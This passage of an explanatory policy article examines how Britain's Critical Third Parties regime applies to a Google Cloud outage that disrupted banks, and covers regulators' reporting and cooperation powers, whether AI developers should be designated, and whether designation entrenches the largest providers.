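Most of the duties that might have exposed Google's weaknesses were not yet due on October 20. The interim self-assessment was due on October 13, the day before the generator test that led Google to take one of the site's two power feeds out of service for repairs, so even a careful assessment delivered on time could not have mentioned them. Google probably would not have expected to notify a regulator of the repairs either, because data centres routinely repair electrical equipment.

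A finished map should have shown where each copy of Apigee X ran, but only if Google had checked the actual locations instead of copying them from the design. Testing the loss of a whole zone might have revealed how little spare capacity the other two had and how much their control systems depended on the lost one. The rules require both exercises, and if Google had completed them before the outage, the regime could plausibly have reduced the disruption.

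The rules were much less likely to have prevented the power failure itself, because an ordinary generator test would probably not have exposed the controller's misleading voltage reading. Better maintenance rules might have helped. For example, regulators could ask a provider to have staff ready at the manual controls whenever a site is down to one feed.

*Europe’s financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks* (Seers and Howcroft, 2026) reports that a Google spokesperson described the building as a "third-party facility". The first British list contained no data centre landlords, whereas the European list has two. British regulators would therefore have had to deal with the building's owner mainly through Google, which must manage risks from its suppliers. If several cloud providers rent space from the same landlord, regulators could find the shared building by comparing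 the providers' maps, but those are not due until 2027.

### What the regulators can investigate

Google had to report the incident to the regulators if it seriously disrupted a systemic service. It almost certainly did, because Revolut's customers could not pay by card or withdraw cash for hours. Google's published incident report is separate from the final report to the regulators, but it covers much of what that report should contain, including the cause and the planned repairs. Google has not said when it first notified the regulators.

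The time at which Google told the regulators and the affected banks is important because its own monitoring raised an alarm at 07:04, but its first public notice came at 09:35. If Google told them shortly after the alarm, the reporting system worked even though the public notice was late. If they also had to wait until 09:35, Google would have difficulty arguing that it reported without undue delay.

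The day after the outage, the FCA said it was "engaging with Google" and the Bank of England declined to comment, Seers and Howcroft reported. The Treasury Committee had already written to both to ask how they had responded, how large the disruption was, and whether it had caused financial harm. Neither regulator appears to have announced an investigation or any action against Google since. They may well be asking questions in private, because regulators seldom discuss the companies they oversee while an inquiry is under way.

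The Committee's question about the size of the disruption may be hard to answer well because Britain does not yet have an equivalent of the EU's yearly registers of technology contracts. New rules described in HFW's *UK* will require financial firms to report operational incidents and their most important outside suppliers from March 18, 2027. Until then, the regulators have to combine Google's account with what they can learn from individual banks.

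The regulators can still do two things that Google's customers cannot. They can demand evidence that Google checked similar sites worldwide for the same controller mistake by November 15, as it promised. They can also ask Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle whether their generators depend on the same kind of reading. A competitor that studied Google's report might check this anyway, but the regulators can make sure that all three do.

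The regulators' authority covers only services for financial firms. Breese (2026) reports in *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* that a Microsoft outage lasting a few days in November disrupted email at almost all National Health Service trusts, and some hospitals cancelled operations. Courts and police forces also had trouble. Microsoft was already a critical third party, but financial regulators had no power to make it protect hospitals. They could require Microsoft to fix a fault that also threatened banks, which would help hospitals using the same service.

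### Two groups of supervisors with the same questions

Both the EU and Britain have designated companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The European Banking Authority also contacted Google about the outage, because the London region serves customers in other countries. Without some coordination, Google's engineers might have had to explain the same switch to two groups of supervisors while still repairing databases.

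The British regulators and the three European authorities signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) describes it as a memorandum of understanding to support coordination and information sharing. Each side keeps its own powers and makes its own decisions, so the agreement does not let the European authorities use Britain's power to issue directions.

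The agreement could be most useful where their powers differ. If both groups want the same weakness corrected, the Europeans can penalise a provider that withholds information about it, and the British can order the provider to fix it. The two groups could also make conflicting demands, for example if one wants a provider to keep backup copies inside its own territory and the other wants them in a different country. Neither has published an account of how they worked together after the London outage.

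### Should AI companies be on the list?

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. The committee, which was investigating the use of AI in finance, also criticised the regime's "slow" introduction, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*.

The Committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA in April. The Treasury agreed that the safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier under existing law if the supplier's failure would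 threaten financial stability. She rejected the Committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". She wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that created a risk to the whole system, but warned that this might change quickly.

The Treasury met the deadline for cloud providers more than five months early. The Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might still need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grew, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). The Treasury has already designated companies other than the big cloud providers. Wraight reported that five more companies joined the list in November, including the asset manager BlackRock and the financial data company Bloomberg.

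The best argument for designating AI developers is that some of their failures are unrelated to their cloud providers. In March 2026, Anthropic traced a Claude outage to maintenance on its own main database. Regulators who oversaw only Amazon and Google would have had no right to ask Anthropic what it was doing to prevent a repeat. The Treasury designates companies rather than individual products, so it would not need to designate a developer again for each new model. The regulators would only have to keep the list of systemic services up to date.

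Breeden's argument for waiting is reasonable as long as banks can do without the models for a day. But banks could start to depend on a model faster than the authorities can respond. At the Treasury's expected pace, a supplier the regulators recommended today would join the list in about six months and complete its first map a year after that. Regulators should therefore recommend a developer when banks begin to build payments or fraud checks around its models, rather than wait for a serious outage.

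Many banks buy AI models through a cloud provider that is already on the list, so the regulators could also cover some of the risk more quickly by treating that provider's AI platform as a systemic service. This would bring the platform's maps, tests and incident reports under their oversight without a new designation. It would help with faults in the platform, but not with faults in the developer's own systems or with banks that buy directly from a developer.

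Designation would still leave some AI risks uncovered. The fundamental rules don't cover a provider's finances, so if a developer ran out of money, regulators would have to rely on the rules about ending a service. The tests also deal mainly with disruption, but a model could do a lot of damage without an outage, for example if an update made it block twice as many legitimate payments at ten banks. The banks would have to detect that themselves, perhaps by comparing the new model's decisions with the old one's before switching.

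### Does designation help the biggest firms?

Critics might object that designation will strengthen the companies whose size caused the concern. A bank manager choosing between Google and a small cloud company may feel safer with Google because the Bank of England oversees it, and may also assume that the government would work harder to keep a designated company running. If enough banks think this way, the regime will increase the concentration it was meant to make safer.

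The regulators' rules forbid a provider to suggest that designation means they approve of or endorse it. The FCA adds that designation is different from authorisation, the permission a bank needs to operate. A bank that chooses a designated provider must still make its own checks. A small provider can sell to banks without designation, and it avoids the cost of the maps, tests and yearly reports that designation requires.

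This is a good answer to the claim that designation shuts out competitors, but the rules can't control what a cautious bank manager concludes from a designation. Google Cloud told customers that its designation marked "a milestone in our ongoing commitment to the financial sector". It didn't claim the regulators' approval, but it presented designation as something a bank might welcome.

The largest providers were dominant well before anyone designated them. Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that very few customers switched providers. Without designation, banks would have been just as dependent on these companies, and no one would have examined the shared risk.

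The regulators could weaken any advantage a provider gains from being designated by publishing comparable figures on how often each designated provider's systemic services fail and how long they take to recover. These figures would give a bank manager a better reason to choose a provider than its designation. Smaller companies could publish the same figures voluntarily, and a reliable one might win business as a result.
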